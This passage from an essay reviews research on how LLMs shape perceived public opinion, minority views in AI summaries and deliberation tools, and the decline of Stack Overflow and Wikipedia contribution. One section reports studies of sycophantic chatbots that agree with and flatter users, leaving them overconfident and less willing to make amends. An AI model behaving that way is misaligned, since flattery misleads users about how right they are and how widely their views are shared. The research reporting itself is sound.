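Experiments have mostly measured readers' own views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages, and those shown an AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), users' agreement with the AI's opinion rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after they read its answer. Neither result shows how many other people these readers thought agreed with them.

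In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American adults to state a political position and estimate how far Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. Each person then talked to a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and was randomly assigned to agree or disagree with them. People who talked to an agreeing bot from the opposing party placed that whole party about 11 points closer to their own position than people who talked to an agreeing bot from their own party. Their own positions barely changed.

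A single bot, expressing an opinion that researchers had assigned it, changed how people saw a party of millions, though nearly all the effects were gone after a month. The bot claimed to be a party member, which gave people some reason to generalize from it. An ordinary assistant makes no such claim. Readers might infer less from its answers, or more if they think of it as neutral.

Such inferences can also make people more accurate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 partisans to estimate the other party's attitudes to environmentally friendly consumption before and after a ten-minute chat with a bot playing a typical member. Accuracy improved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, even though the bots were caricatures. The Republican bot scored 3.08, while real Republicans averaged 3.73, but Democrats' initial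 estimates were even less accurate, so the chat brought them closer to the truth. This part of the research had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time. The result still counts against a simple version of Burton's warning, because a distorted source can correct people whose beliefs were less accurate to begin with.

### Summaries of public consultations

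Losing a minority view has more direct consequences when officials read a summary instead of the comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 LLMs summarize public opinions. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary captured each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

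Opinions from people who considered themselves a minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. Randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002. The gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, but the gaps recurred across models. They suggest that summaries give minority views less weight. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, Burton described a more serious risk, that such views would be "unrepresented" in LLMs' answers. The two groups hardly overlapped. Some people who considered themselves a minority had written opinions with ordinary content, so they had misjudged public opinion without a chatbot's influence.

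LLMs can also change what people tell regulators. *DOCKET* (2026) compared public comments on proposed US regulations with comments written by LLMs. Procedural points made up 60% of the claims in the LLMs' comments and 16% in people's, while the share of claims from personal experience fell to 0.8% in the LLMs' comments. An agency that received mostly comments like these would learn little about how a rule affects people's lives.

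### Systems that bring out disagreement

Burton favours using LLMs as mediators and devil's advocates. An early test of mediation was the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Burton's co-author Michiel Bakker helped to build it. Members of a group write their opinions, and an LLM drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. Members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

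In experiments with 5,734 participants, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at 56% of cases according to *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The machine was better at presenting the majority's position and about as good at including the minority's. A later essay from the team, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), says that the first statements weighted the two sides in proportion to their size, and that the revised statements gave minorities more than their share. A summary can therefore preserve minority views, especially if dissenters can object to the first draft.

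The groups also ended up less divided, which is welcome if they found real common ground but less so if people simply gave way. In The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Bakker and Tessler acknowledge that such a system could favour majority opinions. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the election's voting rule, which can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. It proposes a rule that would always guarantee minorities some influence, including the power to avoid the statements they most oppose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe the philosophical objection that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus.

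Other systems present a range of opinions instead of looking for a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which maps disagreement by grouping participants according to how they vote on each other's comments. It also describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If opinion were split 70 to 30, about three in ten statements would go to the minority. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot added arguments that nobody had yet raised, and the range of arguments widened even when participants knew the bot was an AI.

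*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested ways of drawing a wider range of opinions from seven models on 100 questions. Telling a model to be diverse, or raising the setting that makes its output more random, achieved almost nothing. Giving the model a basic persona achieved most of the gain, and adding more detail didn't reliably help. Different ways of having models interact produced largely different opinions, so combining them yielded a wider range than refining any one. For someone with only a chat window, asking the model how opinion divides, as Jang and colleagues did, seems more promising than asking it to be diverse.

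### Models that agree with everyone

Burton observes that models tend to agree with the user, which could cause a different error. Suppose 70 of 100 people hold one view and 30 hold another, and they all reveal their opinions to a model that always agrees. The model will give 70 replies supporting the majority view and 30 supporting the minority view, the same totals as a model that answers in proportion. But each reply goes to someone who already holds the view it supports, so all 100 people may come away believing their view is widely supported.

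People already tend to overestimate how many others would choose as they did. Psychologists call this the "false consensus effect", which is narrower than what Burton means by "false consensus". Ross and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 with 504 Stanford undergraduates, in studies that *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarizes.

Chatbots could well strengthen the effect. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which agreeable chatbots validated users almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted them more for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which involved 1,604 people, flattering answers about personal conflicts made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that information chosen to suit users' hypotheses raised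 their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. These findings concern how sure people are that they are right, which is different from how many others they think agree with them.

An agreeable model would also work against the spiral of silence, since dissenters who feel supported have less reason to keep quiet. The type of error may depend on how the user phrases the question, with the model more likely to give the most common view if the question is neutral and to agree with the user if the question reveals their opinion.

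## Whether people stop contributing to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

The fourth warning is about incentives to contribute. A programmer who posts a question on Stack Overflow wants to fix one problem, but the question and its answers stay online for anyone who later gets the same error. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the fix may be just as good and arrive sooner, but nobody else will see it.

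The loss can then lead to further losses. Volunteers have fewer questions to choose from and get fewer votes and thanks, so some stop answering. People who still post questions wait longer for a reply, which gives them a reason to try a chatbot too. LLM developers lose a source of new training text, while programmers' questions accumulate in the private logs of a few companies.

Chatbots affect contributions to Wikipedia less directly than contributions to Stack Overflow, where asking a question is itself a contribution. A chatbot mostly replaces reading a Wikipedia article, and few readers ever edit one. A drop in readership is therefore at most an early sign that contributions will fall. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the encyclopedia, fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline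 in Human Visitors*.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) ran the first major test in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* They compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, where programmers had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT was less able to answer. If programmers everywhere had been asking fewer questions, activity on the Russian and Chinese sites should have fallen too.

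In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, they estimated that Stack Overflow's activity fell by about 25% relative to the other sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. For example, if weekly posts fell from 100 to 96 on the other sites and from 100 to 72 on Stack Overflow, the relative fall would be 25%, because 72 is three-quarters of 96. The true effect was probably larger, because some people on the other sites also used ChatGPT.

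The published paper reports no significant change in the votes that posts received, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners. This suggests that the forum lost more than trivial or repeated questions, whose loss would matter little. Later research cited in *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) found that the remaining questions had become harder. Both findings can be right, since votes don't measure difficulty. The harder questions suggest that people still turn to the forum when a chatbot fails them.

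By 2026, people were asking too few questions on Stack Overflow for this to be much reassurance. The figures below come from Stack Overflow's public database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
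| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

Even if only one in twenty questions was hard in 2016, people posted about six times as many hard questions a month that year as they posted questions of any kind in July 2026. The database omits deleted posts, and older posts have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably a little steeper.

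Poleg argues in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that AI isn't solely to blame for Stack Overflow's decline, because questions peaked long before generative AI and a moderators' strike also disrupted the site in 2023. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* also dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT, but finds that it accelerated when ChatGPT came out.

Such a large acceleration is hard to attribute to other causes. Between 2020 and 2022, questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, people would have posted roughly 820,000 in 2025, over seven times the actual number. The strike can't explain the 25% estimate, because it began in June 2023, just after the six months the estimate covers.

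Stack Overflow's reputation for hostility probably did play a part. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% met obstacles such as closure, no reply or unexplained negative scores. Users had put up with this for years, but chatbots let them ask their questions elsewhere without the hostility.

These figures measure how many questions people ask, so they are more direct evidence that people have less need to ask than that they are less willing to help. People who still enjoy answering programmers' questions have few chances to do so on a site that gets fewer than 50 questions a day.

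### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia's readership has fallen far less than the number of questions on Stack Overflow. Human pageviews from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. However, human readers have become difficult to count. An apparent surge of readers from Brazil turned out to be bots built to look human, and the Pew Research Center puts bot traffic at more than 88 billion views in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) describes the loss of pageviews and Google referrals as "a structural shift" in its draft plan for 2026–27.

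It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that Google's AI summaries cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. PPC Land describes a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which the summaries cut clicks to other sites by 39.8%. The larger figure covers only searches where a summary appeared, which may explain part of the difference between the two.

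The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, cites an outside estimate that visits to the site fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. The writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects a generational change.

According to the same article, new registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, while edits rose by 37%. The fall in registrations began several years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. The rise in edits is only partly reassuring, because one dedicated person can make thousands. Research on ChatGPT's effect has so far found little change in editing. But readers can take years to become regular editors, so a loss of recruits now might not reduce editing for some time.

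### When an LLM makes contributing easier

LLMs can also make contributing easier. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, studied WikiVault, a tool that a volunteer built for Korean Wikipedia with funding and testing from the local Wikimedia association. People use it almost entirely to translate English articles into Korean. It also adapts the links, citations and templates that ordinary translation software tends to break.

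In the ten months after WikiVault's launch in spring 2025, 55 people used it, about one in 900 of Korean Wikipedia's editors. With it, they created 7,607 articles, or 11.1% of all new ones, and added 27% of all new text. The study shows that a few dozen people could produce far more than before, but it doesn't show that Korean Wikipedia lost contributors over this period.

The researchers matched 4,360 of these articles with others that editors had created in the same week on similar topics. The WikiVault articles were 68% longer than their matches at first and still 65% longer twelve weeks later, so most of the extra text survived. They had more readers than their matches for the first two weeks, but only about half as many by the end. The researchers did not check whether the articles were accurate.

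Someone also has to review all this text. Some editors published translations straight away and planned to check them later. One administrator counted 3,366 articles awaiting review, and in February 2026 the community limited each person's daily use of WikiVault. Another editor had proposed the limit partly out of fear that the backlog would lead to a complete ban on AI.

WikiVault also brings English Wikipedia's judgments about what matters into Korean Wikipedia. Editors worried that the Korean site would become a copy of the English one, which would add to the bias towards English sources that Wright and colleagues found in LLMs' answers. But so far editors have kept adding about as much as before to articles with no English counterpart, and the community has organized events to write about local subjects.

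Song and colleagues are most concerned about who will govern the site later. Nearly 80% of WikiVault's users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it. They could spot a bad translation or an unsuitable source because they had spent years editing by hand. Newcomers who start with the tool may never acquire that judgment, and the site could grow while fewer people are able to look after it.

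Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used LLMs on the site. Experienced editors used the models to take on unfamiliar topics, and other editors usually welcomed the results. One received praise for copyediting that ChatGPT had done. The models also made it easier for newcomers to start, but the interviews suggest that newcomers already have trouble judging whether the text meets rules they haven't learned. One reread a draft several times without being able to tell what to cut. Another got a message objecting to LLM text as soon as he posted his article.

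Only a few of the 16 interviewees were newcomers, and the researchers did not interview people who had given up on LLMs or never tried them. Still, the interviews suggest one reason easier writing might not bring in more lasting contributors. Beginners used to learn the rules through small corrections, but LLMs let them skip straight to work that requires knowing the rules.

### Has the knowledge disappeared or moved?

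Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, question the broader claim that generative AI erodes shared knowledge. They are responding to Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, in which good AI advice leads people to learn less. Kallel and El Louadi find this plausible but argue that nobody has observed the whole process at the scale of a society. They reduce the argument to a simple equation, and then add a term for what AI contributes:

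next year's stock = (1 − δ)G + λe + γA

G is the current stock of general knowledge, and δ is the share that goes out of date each year. People's effort is e, and λ is how much public knowledge each unit of effort yields. A is what AI systems produce, and γ is the rate at which this output enters the stock. The original model sets γ to zero.

Suppose that each year a tenth of the stock goes out of date and people add 8 units. The stock settles at 80 units, where gains and losses balance. If AI leads people to add only 4 units, it settles at 40. But if AI systems contribute 4 units of their own, it stays at 80.

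Kallel and El Louadi are right that γ isn't zero. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures biologists everywhere can use. LLMs also now prove new theorems. AI could raise λ too, for example by helping a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation. WikiVault similarly let the same editors publish more. But the public gains only if someone publishes the result. Even an original solution to a programmer's problem adds nothing to the stock of public knowledge if it stays in a private chat.

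Their main argument about the evidence is that Stack Overflow may have declined because discussion moved elsewhere. Programmers may be reasoning as much as ever, but in private chats and company wikis where researchers can't count it. This is a good objection to the claim that society as a whole knows less, but a much weaker one to Burton's warning, which is about openly readable knowledge. An explanation that moves from a public page to a private log is lost to the public, even though somebody still has it. The objection would succeed against Burton's warning if the discussion had moved to other open places, such as public code repositories. Testing that would require tracking many sites together.

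They also point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves, although the collapse depends on it. They expect people who contribute only to solve their own problem to stop quickly, and those with professional or social reasons to carry on. The contrast between Stack Overflow's questions and Wikipedia's edits fits this well, but it doesn't measure effort, because a programmer who stops posting may still be thinking hard.

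The theory also predicts that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where public discussion largely stops. Programming is a natural test, and LLMs have kept improving at it since 2022. That is evidence against a rapid collapse, but a slower one remains possible. Models can still train on Stack Overflow's archive of roughly 24 million questions, and AI developers can generate new code and test whether it runs. But neither source can fully replace people's reports of problems with software released after they stopped posting.

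### Training on text that models wrote

If people write less in public, a larger share of new text online will come from LLMs, and later models will learn from it. Researchers have already detected a growing share of AI-generated text in new Wikipedia articles. This could lead to model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated text lose quality and rare content. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2024.

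Rare content disappears first because a sample can miss it by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 100 texts, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 100 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from texts that omit the fact, it can't recover it. Real models also make mistakes, which later models then copy.

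Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models would degrade less than one when trained repeatedly on model-written text. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, so each copy learned from a different part. The researchers then pooled and shuffled new text written by the models and divided it among them for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted the original human text.

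A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. The group of 16 began badly because each model was trained on so little data, but it improved over time. Mixing in 10% human text each round also slowed the collapse, but less than using more models did. When the researchers used a larger model and more data, the advantage of using several different models grew.

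The models in these experiments had at most about 350 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns, while the largest commercial models probably have trillions. Commercial developers also train on much of the same web text and can filter out poor material, so having several companies doesn't guarantee the variety that Hodel and West created. Qiu and colleagues' finding that different models give answers with much the same content suggests that commercial models vary less than the number of brands implies. Variety among models can also only slow the loss of what people have already written, so people would still have to describe new bugs.

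### What might bring contributors back

Fono and colleagues propose that LLM developers send questions back to the forums. In each round, a developer picks a limited number of questions that its model answers poorly, and the forum chooses which to publish. Neither has to reveal how it chooses. The developer gets expert answers to train its model on, and the forum gets new questions and visitors.

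The researchers simulated this with real Stack Exchange questions and three open models. They measured a question's value to the developer by a model's uncertainty about it, and its value to the forum by its number of views. The questions most valuable to the developer often differed from those most valuable to the forum. Even so, the developer got 51% to 63% of the benefit it was estimated to get if both sides cooperated fully and kept no secrets, and the forum got 58% to 70%.

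The scheme directly addresses Stack Overflow's shortage of questions, but the simulation did not include anyone answering them. Fono and colleagues rule out payments because volunteers work for reputation and a sense of belonging, and might feel exploited if the site earned money from their answers. Volunteers might feel similarly about writing free training material for an AI company, even if the company paid nothing for it.

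*Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation already charges companies such as Google and Meta for their heavy use of its articles, and slows access for certain scrapers. This money can pay for servers and make up for lost donations, but it doesn't go to editors or give potential editors a new reason to start.

Stack Overflow has less to sell. PPC Land notes that the site's open licences weaken its bargaining position, and few developers will pay much for 1,442 new questions a month. Selling access can also annoy the people who wrote the answers. When the company announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted or defaced their own posts in protest.

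Volunteers may care more about credit than about payments to the site. The Wikimedia Foundation is developing a framework for how other services should attribute Wikipedia's content, and The Signpost reported in May 2026 that the foundation hopes to persuade at least four companies to feature that content prominently with proper attribution. If developers disclosed their training data, as Burton and his co-authors urge, it would help other sites ask for attribution too. The foundation plans to count how many people reach its sites through services that use the framework. It would also need to count how many of them go on to edit to learn whether the framework helps with contribution as well as readership.
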